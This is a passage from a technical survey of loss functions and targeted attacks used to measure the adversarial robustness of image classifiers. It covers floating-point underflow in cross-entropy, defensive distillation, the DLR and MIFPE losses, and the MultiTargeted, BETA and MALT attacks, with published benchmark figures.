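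| Multiplier | Gap between cat and dog | 1 − p_y, exact | 1 − p_y in 32 bits | First step for (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | down, up |
| 10 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | down, up |
| 50 | 20 | 2.1 × 10^−9 | 0 | up, up |
| 300 | 120 | 7.7 × 10^−53 | 0 | none |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's term disappears once the gap exceeds about 16.6. Rounding distorts it even at smaller gaps, making it about 17% too large at a gap of 15. The wrong classes' terms become zero only at much larger gaps, when their probabilities underflow, meaning they are too small for the format to hold. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, put the underflow threshold at a gap of 16.64 for 16-bit numbers, 103.28 for 32-bit and 744.44 for 64-bit. Above the threshold, the whole gradient is zero, and measured robust accuracy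 equals ordinary accuracy.

When the gap is between 16.6 and 103, the result depends on the order of the calculation. The regrouped formula, which sums p_i · (∇z_i − ∇z_y) over the wrong classes, gives the right signs at a gap of 20 because it never subtracts 1 from a number close to 1, whereas standard software computes p_y − 1 directly. Restarts also help in the toy case, since about 35% of random starting points have a gap below 16.6.

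### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed a defence called defensive distillation, which produces very large logits as a side effect of training. It works as follows:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before softmax.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives to each training image, such as 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
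3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing its logits by T.
4. Use the second network without the division.

The second network has to learn logits about T times larger than usual to reach high probabilities despite the division. The logits stay that large when the division stops. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this on MNIST with T = 100 in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one.

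An earlier attack by Papernot's group, which changes a small number of pixels, succeeded on only 0.45% of images against the distilled network. Large logits interfere with this attack whichever gradient it uses. If it uses the gradient of the probabilities, that gradient vanishes. If it uses the gradient of the logits, as in its original form, a rise in a logit from −100 to −90 counts as much as any other rise of 10, although the class's probability stays practically zero.

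Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before softmax, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network. The comparison isn't entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to the distilled network, but it provides no evidence that distillation made the network harder to attack.

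In their longer paper of the same year, Carlini and Wagner computed the objective from the logits, without softmax. They compared several objectives and found that the choice could greatly change an attack's success. Their three attacks, one each for the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. (The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels.) All three succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The untargeted form of their objective is the margin loss, which much of the literature calls the CW loss.

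Later work suggests that defensive distillation was weaker than it had seemed, even against simple attacks. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, notes that it can be seen as a form of gradient masking. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler targeted attacks than Carlini and Wagner's also defeat it. One possible reason is that the gradient of targeted cross-entropy doesn't vanish in the same way. When p_y is close to 1, the gradient of log p_t is close to ∇z_t − ∇z_y, however large the gap. This works only if the software computes log p_t from the logits, because a probability that has underflowed to zero has no usable logarithm.

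### Why the margin loss survives rescaling

Multiplying the logits by 50 multiplies the margin loss's gradient (∇z_r − ∇z_y, where r is the runner-up class) by 50 but doesn't change its signs, so an ℓ∞ search takes the same steps.

Croce and Hein showed how the scale of the logits affects PGD, using a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained with a method called neural level sets. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss at a budget of 0.031, with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to bring the measured robust accuracy much closer to the true value. Yu and Xu later found that the gaps between this network's top two logits are in the thousands.

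### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

The margin loss keeps its direction under rescaling, but its value still depends on the scale, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, whose value doesn't depend on the scale:

DLR loss = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the constant cancels. Adding a constant to all the logits changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. At the toy image the loss is −0.40/1.55, or −0.26, and with logits 50 times larger it is −20/77.5, which is also −0.26. Like the margin loss, this loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong.

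The formula needs a third logit, and no rearrangement can avoid this. With two classes, the only quantity that stays the same when both logits shift is their difference. Removing the scale from that difference leaves only its sign, which is the prediction itself and has no slope to climb. The targeted version of DLR needs four classes:

targeted DLR loss = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

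With the original denominator, a target that happened to be the third-highest class would give a constant loss of −1.

The denominator also changes the direction of the search. While the prediction is correct, the DLR gradient points in the direction

∇z_r − (1 − ρ) · ∇z_y − ρ · ∇z_(3), where ρ = (z_y − z_r) / (z_y − z_(3))

So the search raises the runner-up's logit and divides the downward push between the true class and the third class. SDM's third stage does something similar with probabilities. As the runner-up's logit approaches the true class's, ρ falls to zero and the search moves in the same direction as it would under the margin loss. But if the runner-up and the third class have similar logits, both far below the true class's, ρ is close to 1. With logits of 10, 1 and 0.9, 99% of the downward push goes to the third class, so the search does little to lower the true class's logit.

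Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, with 100 steps and five restarts. With Auto-PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for the margin loss and 48.53% for DLR. With the best fixed-step version of PGD, the margin loss and DLR gave nearly the same average, at 50.42% and 50.47%. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. For networks trained under an ℓ2 budget, the choice of loss made little difference. Croce and Hein chose DLR for AutoAttack.

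### Rescaling the logits before cross-entropy

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy and changed the scale of its input. Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimizing the impact of floating-point errors"), divides the logits by the current gap Δ between the top two:

MIFPE loss = cross-entropy of (T · z / Δ), with T = 1

After the division, the gap is always exactly 1. The toy logits become 5, 4 and 1.125, with probabilities of 0.720, 0.265 and 0.015, and these values are the same if the original logits are 50 times larger. The software has to treat Δ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, which programmers call detaching it. Otherwise the rescaled gap would be a constant with zero gradient, and the search would have no gradient from the quantity it most needs to change.

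Yu and Xu tested the losses in PGD with 100 steps, momentum and a shrinking step size. The networks below are named after their training methods. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy on RobustBench for each network, from combined attacks with at least 4,900 steps.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
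|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Neural level sets, ResNet-18 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 39.77 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Hypersphere embedding, WRN-34-20 | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 | 53.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Fast adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Adversarial weight perturbation, WRN-34-10 | 33.09 | 30.74 | 31.13 | 29.35 | 28.86 |
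| ImageNet, 4/255 | Robustness library, ResNet-50 | 32.16 | 32.24 | 32.80 | 29.60 | 29.22 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Fast adversarial training, small network | 86.82 | 86.96 | 87.42 | 86.57 | 82.93 |

MIFPE found more errors than the other three losses on every network that Yu and Xu tested. Its lead over the margin loss on CIFAR-10 ranges from almost nothing to a little over two percentage points. The lead doesn't depend on momentum or the shrinking step size. Without either, what appears to be the TRADES network (the caption names a different one) had an accuracy of 53.42% under MIFPE, 54.23% under the margin loss and 55.46% under cross-entropy.

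### Choosing the scaling factor

Yu and Xu picked T = 1 by experiment. In a follow-up paper, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived a factor t* that the attack recalculates at every step. They call the resulting loss T-MIFPE.

The derivation starts from the part of the gradient that closes the gap the attacker cares about. With the logits multiplied by c = t/Δ, that part has a coefficient such as c(1 − p_top), where p_top is the highest probability after scaling. Yu and colleagues bound the relative error by a fixed rounding error divided by the size of this part, so the best t is the one that makes the coefficient largest. The answer depends on whether the attack has a target and whether it has already succeeded:

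| Situation | Coefficient to make large | Scaling factor t* |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, prediction still correct | c(1 − p_top) | solution of t = Δ · B(B − 1)/(−S) |
| Untargeted, prediction already wrong | c · p_top | larger of 1 and λΔ/(z_top − z_y) |
| Targeted, target not yet predicted | c(p_top − p_t) | larger of 1 and λΔ/(z_top − z_t) |
| Targeted, target predicted | c(1 − p_top) | solution of t = Δ · B(B − 1)/(−S) |

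B is the sum of exp(c(z_j − z_top)) over all classes, and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by z_j − z_top. λ is the underflow threshold. In the two middle rows, the coefficient keeps growing with t, so t* is the largest t that avoids underflow.

B and S depend on t, so the equation for t* has to be solved numerically. With two classes it reduces to t = 1 + e^−t, which gives t ≈ 1.28. At t = 1 the coefficient is 97% of its maximum, so the original choice left little room for improvement.

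The measured gains are correspondingly small. In 100-step tests, T-MIFPE reduced accuracy by at most 0.19 points compared with MIFPE, and it did slightly worse on the two ImageNet networks. Yu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, which can stop at the first error, so only the formula in the table's first row is relevant to robust accuracy. Their figures for cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR also match the 2023 figures to the last digit, although their paper describes a different step-size schedule. They probably reused the earlier figures instead of testing the older losses again.

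The theory is also flawed because it treats the rounding error as a fixed amount. That suits the subtraction 1 − p_y when p_y is near 1, but the rounding error of a product grows and shrinks with the product, so multiplying the coefficient by a larger c doesn't make it more accurate.

### How much of the overestimate comes from rounding?

For the neural level sets network, numerical failure explains nearly all of it. Cross-entropy leaves 79.12% robust accuracy and the margin loss 40.07%, within a third of a point of the lowest known figure. Even a single fast gradient sign step with MIFPE reduced accuracy to 49.76%, far below what 100 steps with cross-entropy achieved. (Yu and Xu's caption attributes this result to TRADES, but the figures match the neural level sets network.)

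The gaps are much smaller in most of the other networks. Yu and Xu found that they don't exceed 10 in the TRADES network and are below 1 in the hypersphere embedding network, so neither network comes near underflow. They attribute cross-entropy's remaining weakness to ordinary rounding, which they argue gets worse as the image approaches the decision boundary. In their measurements on TRADES, failed cross-entropy runs came close to the boundary within a few steps and then stayed on the correct side, while runs with MIFPE crossed it.

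Yu and Xu's own test of precision counts against this explanation. They repeated the PGD attack on the TRADES network in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and the measured accuracy hardly changed. The spacing between numbers is about 500 million times finer in 64 bits than in 32, so if rounding had hidden the errors, 64-bit arithmetic should have revealed many of them. Rounding probably wasn't the main problem on this network, although Yu and Xu conclude from the result that higher precision can't solve the problem.

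A better explanation is that dividing by the gap Δ changes how much weight each wrong class gets. Under MIFPE, a class with logit z_i has exp(−(z_r − z_i)/Δ) times the weight of the runner-up, whose logit is z_r. While Δ is large, several wrong classes have similar weights. As Δ shrinks, the weight moves to the runner-up, much as it does under the probability margin loss. This would also explain the 7.58-point gain on the hypersphere embedding network, where the small gaps suggest that cross-entropy was spreading its weight across many classes.

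Yu and Xu offer another experiment in support of using all the logits. They varied how many logits contributed to the gradient and found that the attack on TRADES grew stronger as the number rose from three to ten. But they excluded logits by scaling them until they underflowed, so the scale changed along with the number of logits, and the two effects can't be separated.

Floating-point error isn't the only cause of failed attacks, and the margin loss provides the clearest evidence. It involves no exponential, so floating-point error in the softmax can't corrupt its gradient, yet it fails badly on some networks. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, Croce and Hein tested one that Zhang and Xu had trained with adversarial interpolation. Auto-PGD left 69.36% robust accuracy with cross-entropy, about 64% with the margin loss and 49.40% with DLR, while AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%. DLR's extra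 push against the third class is a likely reason for its lead over the margin loss here. Scale invariance can't explain that lead, because rescaling doesn't change the signs of the margin gradient.

Choosing the scale carefully doesn't close such gaps either. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with the MMA method, Yu and colleagues measured 47.69% accuracy under attack with cross-entropy and 47.05% with T-MIFPE, the best-scaled loss. AutoAttack lowers the same network's accuracy to 39.76%, so T-MIFPE still missed errors on more than 7% of the test images.

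## Why does attacking one wrong class at a time find more errors?

A search that accepts any wrong class can use all its steps moving toward a class it cannot reach. Running a separate search for each wrong class avoids this. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with adversarial interpolation, for example, untargeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss left robust accuracy at 49.40%. Croce and Hein lowered it to 37.54% by running targeted Auto-PGD against each of the nine wrong classes instead.

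### The MultiTargeted attack

Gowal and colleagues call their version of this idea MultiTargeted. It is ordinary PGD, except that the surrogate loss changes between restarts. For a target class t and true class y, the search climbs the logit difference

L_t = z_t − z_y

The full test runs as follows:

1. List the wrong classes to target.
2. Take the next class t from the list.
3. Draw a random starting point in S(x) and run PGD on z_t − z_y.
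4. Stop as soon as the model predicts any wrong class, whether or not it is t.
5. Repeat lines 3 and 4 for a fixed number of restarts, then return to line 2 until the list runs out.

To use the same amount of compute as ordinary PGD, the tester divides the restarts among the targets. With 180 restarts and nine wrong classes, each class gets 20. If there are too many classes for this, the tester can target only the T wrong classes with the highest logits.

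### Two restarts on a three-class model

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. The numbers here are made up to fit their picture. The true class is 0, the attacker can change the input by any amount u between −1 and 1, and the logit differences are:

- class 1: z_1 − z_0 = −0.5 + 0.3u
- class 2: z_2 − z_0 = −0.5 − 0.8u

The attack cannot reach class 1, because that class still scores 0.2 below the true class at u = 1. Class 2 scores higher than the true class once u drops below −0.625.

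The margin loss is the larger of the two differences, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at u = 0. A run that starts right of 0 climbs towards class 1 and ends at u = 1, where the prediction is still correct. A run that starts left of 0 ends at u = −1, which is an error. Each random start therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5², or 75%. MultiTargeted uses one of its two runs on each class. The run for class 2 moves left from every starting point, so the attack always succeeds.

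The lowest point of the V can also be much closer to the end where the error is. In a more extreme example from the same paper, two restarts on the margin loss find the error only 25% of the time, so each run has about a 13% chance. A tester would need about 32 restarts to find the error with 99% probability, while two targeted runs would still be enough.

To see how common such cases are, Gowal and colleagues drew a million random three-class linear classifiers with weights and biases between −1 and 1. Ordinary PGD with two restarts found the error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. The success rate was 100% when both wrong classes were reachable and 92.39% when only one was. These figures imply that about half of the cases had only one reachable wrong class.

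In this model, PGD always finds an error when both wrong classes are reachable. If they are reachable at opposite ends of the interval, both directions lead to an error. If they are reachable at the same end, both differences increase towards that end, and so does the margin loss. With more than three classes, Gowal and colleagues again found that ordinary PGD did worse when fewer wrong classes were reachable. Good classifiers have few reachable wrong classes, so this weakness matters most for the networks that look most robust.

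### The proof for linear models

Suppose that every logit is a linear function of the input, z_i = w_i · x + b_i, and that S(x) is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted then finds the highest margin loss in S(x) with K − 1 runs, one for each wrong class. The argument has four steps:

1. For a fixed target t, the difference z_t − z_y equals (w_t − w_y) · x + (b_t − b_y). This is also linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere.
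2. A linear function on a convex set has no local maximum below its global maximum. If a higher point existed, the function would rise steadily along the straight line towards it. With enough steps, PGD therefore reaches the maximum from any starting point.
3. The order in which one takes two maxima doesn't matter: max over x′ of max over t of (z_t − z_y) = max over t of max over x′ of (z_t − z_y).
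4. The left side of this equation is the highest margin loss in S(x). The right side is the best result from the K − 1 runs.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the maximum in step 2 has a simple formula:

highest z_t − z_y = (z_t − z_y at the original image) + ε · Σ_i |w_t,i − w_y,i|

If any of these maxima is positive, the attack has found an error; otherwise, S(x) contains none. So for a linear model, a failed MultiTargeted search proves that the model is robust at that image.

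PGD on the margin loss has no such guarantee even for a linear model, because a maximum of several linear functions can have a separate peak at each end, like the V above. Cross-entropy has the same problem, and the input that maximizes it may not be an error, as in the two-coordinate example from Robey and colleagues.

### Where the proof fails for deep networks

Swapping the order of the maxima in step 3 is valid for any network. Step 2 can fail in a deep network, because z_t − z_y can have several peaks and a targeted run can get stuck on a low one.

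Robey and colleagues write that their result on the margin loss holds for arbitrary networks, while Gowal and colleagues' theorem holds only for linear ones. Gowal and colleagues need linearity because they prove that PGD finds the maximum, whereas Robey and colleagues prove only what the maximum would reveal if someone found it.

Gowal and colleagues need the network to be linear only within S(x). They also suggest a looser condition, that the set of logit vectors the network produces from S(x) be convex, but this isn't quite enough because PGD moves through pixel values. Even if the logit vectors form a straight line segment, the network's output may move back and forth along that segment several times as a pixel changes.

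They also give an example where the ordinary margin loss does better. It has two inputs, three classes and linear logits, but the allowed set is not convex. The worst point is in the top-right corner, and the margin loss leads there from more starting points than the separate logit differences do. Shifting the input slightly reverses the result.

The same thing can happen on an ordinary interval if the logits bend. Suppose that the two wrong classes differ from the true class by these amounts, with straight lines between the listed points:

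| u | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 minus true class | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.20 | −0.12 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Class 2 minus true class | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Margin loss | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.12 | 0 | +0.20 |

A run that targets class 1 fails if it starts to the left of 0, because it then goes to u = −1. A run that targets class 2 stops at u = 0.6, just short of the error. But a margin run that starts at −0.3 follows class 2 up to 0.5, where class 1 becomes the runner-up, and then follows class 1 to the error. With small steps, margin runs succeed from 75% of starting points, so two of them find the error about 94% of the time, compared with about 56% for one targeted run per class.

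### Extra restarts or extra targets?

To test whether targeting helps on real networks, Gowal and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They ran MultiTargeted with 20 restarts of 200 steps for each target, using the same settings for every network. They gave ordinary PGD the same total number of steps and tuned its optimiser, step size and loss for each network.

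MultiTargeted found more errors than ordinary PGD on all four networks. Two targets were enough to find clearly more errors on every network except Mądry and colleagues'. Extra restarts of ordinary PGD soon stopped helping. On Mądry and colleagues' network, one restart per target found more errors than hundreds of restarts of ordinary PGD. The differences in accuracy are small, though. In a longer test with 180,000 gradient computations per image, that network's accuracy was 44.51% under ordinary PGD and 44.05% under MultiTargeted.

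*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) also reports that random restarts improve the measured result only marginally. One likely reason is that a random starting point rarely changes which wrong class is ahead, because when every pixel moves at random, most of the effects on a logit difference cancel. In a linear model with 3,072 inputs and weight differences of equal size, a random point in the ℓ∞ box typically changes the logit difference by ε√(3072/3) = 32ε times that size, whereas an attack can change it by 3,072ε times that size, or 96 times as much. Almost every restart therefore begins with the same wrong class ahead, unless two wrong classes are nearly tied at the original image. In the one-input example, by contrast, random starts cover the whole range that the attack can reach.

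On MNIST the advantage often disappears. Gowal and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained networks at a budget of 0.3, with 1,000 steps per run. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Network | PGD, 180 restarts | MultiTargeted, 20 restarts per class | MultiTargeted, 180 restarts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' | 88.49 | 88.89 | 88.45 |
| Comparison network of the same size | 91.98 | 92.96 | 92.05 |
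| Smaller comparison network | 74.13 | 73.56 | 73.11 |

The first two attacks use the same amount of computation, and the last uses nine times as much. On the two larger networks, MultiTargeted needed the extra computation to match ordinary PGD. For these networks, the number of restarts matters more than the choice of loss. On the smaller network, MultiTargeted found more errors than ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation.

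### A measure of local linearity

Gowal and colleagues explain the difference between these networks by how nearly linear each one is within the budget. They measured this as follows:

1. Take a test image and draw 100 random points from its allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of one logit at each point.
3. Stack the 100 gradients as the rows of a matrix.
4. Compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the rows extend along each of several perpendicular directions.
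5. Repeat for every logit and for ten test images, and average.

In a linear network all 100 gradients are identical, so only one singular value is above zero. The faster the values fall after the largest one, the more linear the network should be. The smaller MNIST network measured as more linear than the two larger ones, and the three CIFAR-10 networks as more linear than MNIST networks in general. This matches the attack results, because MultiTargeted did best on the networks whose singular values fell fastest.

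The explanation is plausible, but it rests on six networks and an imperfect measure. A single non-zero singular value means only that all the gradients lie along one line. They can still differ in length or point in opposite directions, so the logit could rise and fall several times and trap a search. The random points also poorly represent the points an attack reaches, for the same reason that random restarts start so similarly.

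### Targeted runs in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein saw a similar split between datasets when they designed AutoAttack. They compared five restarts of untargeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss with one targeted run for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits at the original image. The targeted runs reduced accuracy further in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The exception was a defence that makes the classifier discontinuous. On MNIST, the targeted runs did worse on six of nine networks, did better on two and tied on one, where both attacks reduced accuracy to zero.

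The advantage was 0.94 points on the TRADES network, 8.52 on a network trained with the MMA method and 12.48 on one trained with "sensible adversarial learning". The comparison favours targeting somewhat, because nine runs take 80% more steps than five. But Gowal and colleagues had found an advantage on CIFAR-10 even when both attacks used the same amount of computation, so the extra steps probably don't explain all of it.

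Croce and Hein also chose a targeted version of FAB, the AutoAttack component that searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every class's logit at each step, which takes too much time and memory with a thousand classes. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the true class and the target, so the time and memory needed for a run don't grow with the number of classes. It also found more errors than the untargeted version in 29 of 32 cases outside MNIST.

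### BETA

Robey and colleagues derived almost the same attack as MultiTargeted from their result on the margin loss. Their attack, BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), keeps one altered image for each wrong class and updates each image to increase z_t − z_y. It then returns the image with the highest margin loss. BETA takes its steps with an ordinary optimiser such as RMSprop, which scales each pixel's step by the recent size of its gradient.

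With 30 steps and one restart, BETA brought the accuracy of nine leading CIFAR-10 networks to within 0.03 to 0.17 points of their accuracy under AutoAttack, and was about five times faster. Targeted Auto-PGD, also with 30 steps, matched BETA on one network and did very slightly better on the other eight. Since BETA and targeted Auto-PGD use different optimisers, targeting probably accounts for most of the result.

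BETA's advantage over ordinary PGD is less consistent. Robey and colleagues trained seven ResNet-18 networks by different methods and attacked two saved versions of each. BETA with ten steps per class reduced accuracy further than 40-step PGD in 12 of the 14 comparisons. But ten steps against each of nine classes required 90 gradient computations, more than twice as many as PGD used. This number grows with the number of classes, and an ImageNet image would need 999 searches. Robey and colleagues tested BETA only on CIFAR-10.

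### Choosing which classes to attack

With hundreds of classes, a tester can usually afford to target only a few. AutoAttack takes the nine with the highest logits, but a class with a high logit may be hard to reach. In the earlier model with one adjustable pixel, dog was 0.2 behind cat and truck was 0.5 behind, but truck gained on cat six times as fast. The formula for linear models gives the budget at which each class draws level:

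budget needed for class t = (z_y − z_t) / Σ_i |w_t,i − w_y,i|

Changing the prediction to dog takes a perturbation of 0.2/1, or 0.2, while changing it to truck takes 0.5/6, or about 0.083. With a budget of 0.1, only truck is reachable, so a tester who targeted only the highest-scoring wrong class, dog, would miss the error.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, use a ratio of this kind to rank the targets:

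score of class t = (z_y − z_t) / ‖∇z_t − ∇z_y‖, smallest first

They describe the numerator as the distance to cover and the denominator as the speed. They prove that, for a linear classifier, the class with the smallest score takes the smallest ℓ2 change to reach. The proof doesn't exactly cover their tests, which used ℓ∞ budgets. With those budgets, the denominator for a linear classifier is the sum of absolute gradient entries, as in the formula above.

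MALT, short for "mesoscopic almost linearity targeting", computes the score once, at the original image, for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits. It then runs targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss on the nine classes with the best scores. Melamed and colleagues show two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed and MALT succeeded. The successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, so AutoAttack had never tried them.

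Such images are rare. On five ImageNet networks, accuracy was 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points lower under MALT than under AutoAttack, or one to three extra errors per network on 5,000 test images. On four CIFAR-100 networks, it was zero to 0.07 points lower, or at most seven extra errors on 10,000 images. Scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 made no difference on the one network tested.

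The larger benefit is speed. By Melamed and colleagues' count, MALT needs 1,900 passes through the network per image and AutoAttack needs 9,727. The saving comes from leaving out AutoAttack's other three attacks, not from ranking the targets, since AutoAttack's own targeted Auto-PGD runs take only 1,800 passes. Melamed and colleagues report that MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, so the other attacks found no further errors on these nine networks. They may find more on networks with gradient masking, because MALT has no gradient-free search.

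The ranking is useful only if the gradients at the original image remain a fair guide further away. Melamed and colleagues tested this by moving from each image to a point within the budget in 100 equal steps and measuring

relative change = ‖gradient at the new point − original gradient‖ / ‖original gradient‖

Unlike the singular values, this measure detects changes in the length and sign of the gradient. The gradient barely changed along random directions. It changed only a little with each step along its own direction, which is closer to an attacker's path, but those changes added up. If this is also true of Gowal and colleagues' networks, their random points made the networks look more linear than they are along an attacker's path.

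Melamed and colleagues call a network almost linear at this scale if the relative change shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. They measured about the same relative change in a CIFAR-100 network with 3,072 inputs and an ImageNet network with 150,528. They take this as support, although their definition requires a decrease. They also prove a version of the claim for two-layer networks whose training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, for directions perpendicular to that subspace. Those networks have a single output and so no target classes to rank, so applying the theorem to MALT is an extrapolation.

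A tester can also select the target during the search, as with the probability margin loss of Xie and colleagues. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) start with an untargeted attack and, early in the run, commit to whichever wrong class is ahead. They designed this method for black-box attacks, which use only a model's outputs. Such an attack can drift between wrong classes and waste queries if it only lowers the true class's probability.

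Attacking one wrong class at a time raised the success rate of random-search attacks by up to 27 points in 4,500 runs on five ImageNet classifiers. It didn't help attacks that already used the margin loss. Tariolle and Yger conclude that the method acts as a substitute for that loss. It probably has the same weakness as the margin loss, since the wrong class that leads early in the run may be one the attack can't reach within its budget.

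## Does combining several losses in one search help?

Targeted attacks find more errors by repeating the search for each wrong class, which multiplies the computation. Running one search and changing the loss partway through takes less computation. This usually finds one or two percentage points more errors than the best single loss does in the same number of steps.

### Why a switch can free a stalled search

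A PGD run stalls when projection cancels every step. Whether it stalls at a given point depends on the direction of the gradient, and so on the loss. A search that stalls at a point on one loss usually won't stall there on another.

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, illustrate this with a linear classifier that has two inputs, a and b, which may be negative, and three logits:

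- class 1: 0.3a − 0.3b
- class 2: a − 0.01b
- class 3: −0.25a + 0.75b

The search starts at (−0.45, −0.80), a point whose true class is 1. With these numbers, reaching class 3 takes an ℓ2 change of 0.50 and reaching class 2 takes 0.72. The published example's ℓ2 budget of 0.4 is too small for either, so the budget here is 0.6, which is enough to reach class 3 but not class 2.

Class 2 is the runner-up at the start, so the margin loss moves the search in the direction (0.70, 0.29) to the edge of the allowed disc at (0.10, −0.57), where class 1 still leads by 0.09. The margin gradient there points straight out of the disc, so projection returns every further step to the same point. Class 3 also contributes to the cross-entropy gradient, which is about (0.15, 0.33) at that point. A search that switches to cross-entropy therefore moves around the edge and reaches a point misclassified as class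 3.

Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss can also help. In the two-coordinate example from Robey and colleagues, cross-entropy is highest at a point the model classifies correctly. Climbing the margin loss from that point leads the search to an error.

### Alternating objectives

Antoniou and colleagues tested this on 25 networks from RobustBench: 15 for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. Every attack started from the original image and took 100 steps of fixed size ε/4, with no restarts. An attack with two losses spent 50 steps on each, and an attack with three losses divided the 100 steps equally, so the number of gradient computations stayed the same. Each stage began where the previous one had ended.

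The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five of the networks, listed by their RobustBench names. "CE" is cross-entropy, and an arrow marks a switch.

| Data | Network | CE | Margin | DLR | CE → margin | CE → DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Engstrom2019Robustness | 52.24 | 52.59 | 53.55 | 50.29 | 50.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | Zhang2019You | 46.28 | 47.44 | 47.97 | 45.33 | 45.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Addepalli2021Towards_RN18 | 56.00 | 51.88 | 51.97 | 51.45 | 51.43 |
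| CIFAR-100 | Hendrycks2019Using | 33.17 | 30.84 | 32.34 | 29.43 | 29.43 |
| ImageNet | Salman2020Do_R50 | 38.78 | 37.62 | 38.04 | 35.30 | 35.26 |

Among single losses, the margin loss was best on 22 of the 25 networks, cross-entropy was best on two, and they tied on one. Switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses within one search did better on all 25 than using either loss in the pair alone.

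On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy followed by the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points further than the better of those two losses alone. Cross-entropy followed by DLR lowered it by 1.39 points further than the better of cross-entropy and DLR alone. The two combinations were about equally strong, finishing within 0.1 points of each other on every network. The second gain is larger only because DLR alone was a weaker baseline than the margin loss.

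Using all three losses made almost no further difference. Switching between the margin loss and DLR also didn't help, presumably because their gradients are similar near the decision boundary.

The order of the losses matters. On CIFAR-10, starting with cross-entropy and finishing with the margin loss lowered accuracy by 0.40 points more on average than the reverse order. This fits the earlier finding that cross-entropy is more useful before it is clear which wrong class the search can reach.

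Much of the gain comes from trying two losses. Antoniou and colleagues also ran 50 steps of cross-entropy and 50 steps of the margin loss, each from the original image, and counted an error if either run found one. By their CIFAR-10 figures, this accounts for about 0.77 points of the 1.05-point gain, and continuing from the first stage's final image adds the other 0.28. A weighted sum of the two losses was weaker than switching from one to the other on all 15 networks, and on some it was weaker than the margin loss alone.

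### Imbalanced gradients

The gradient of the margin loss has two parts, one from the runner-up's logit, z_r, and one from −z_y. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes cases where one part is much larger than the other and points in the wrong direction.

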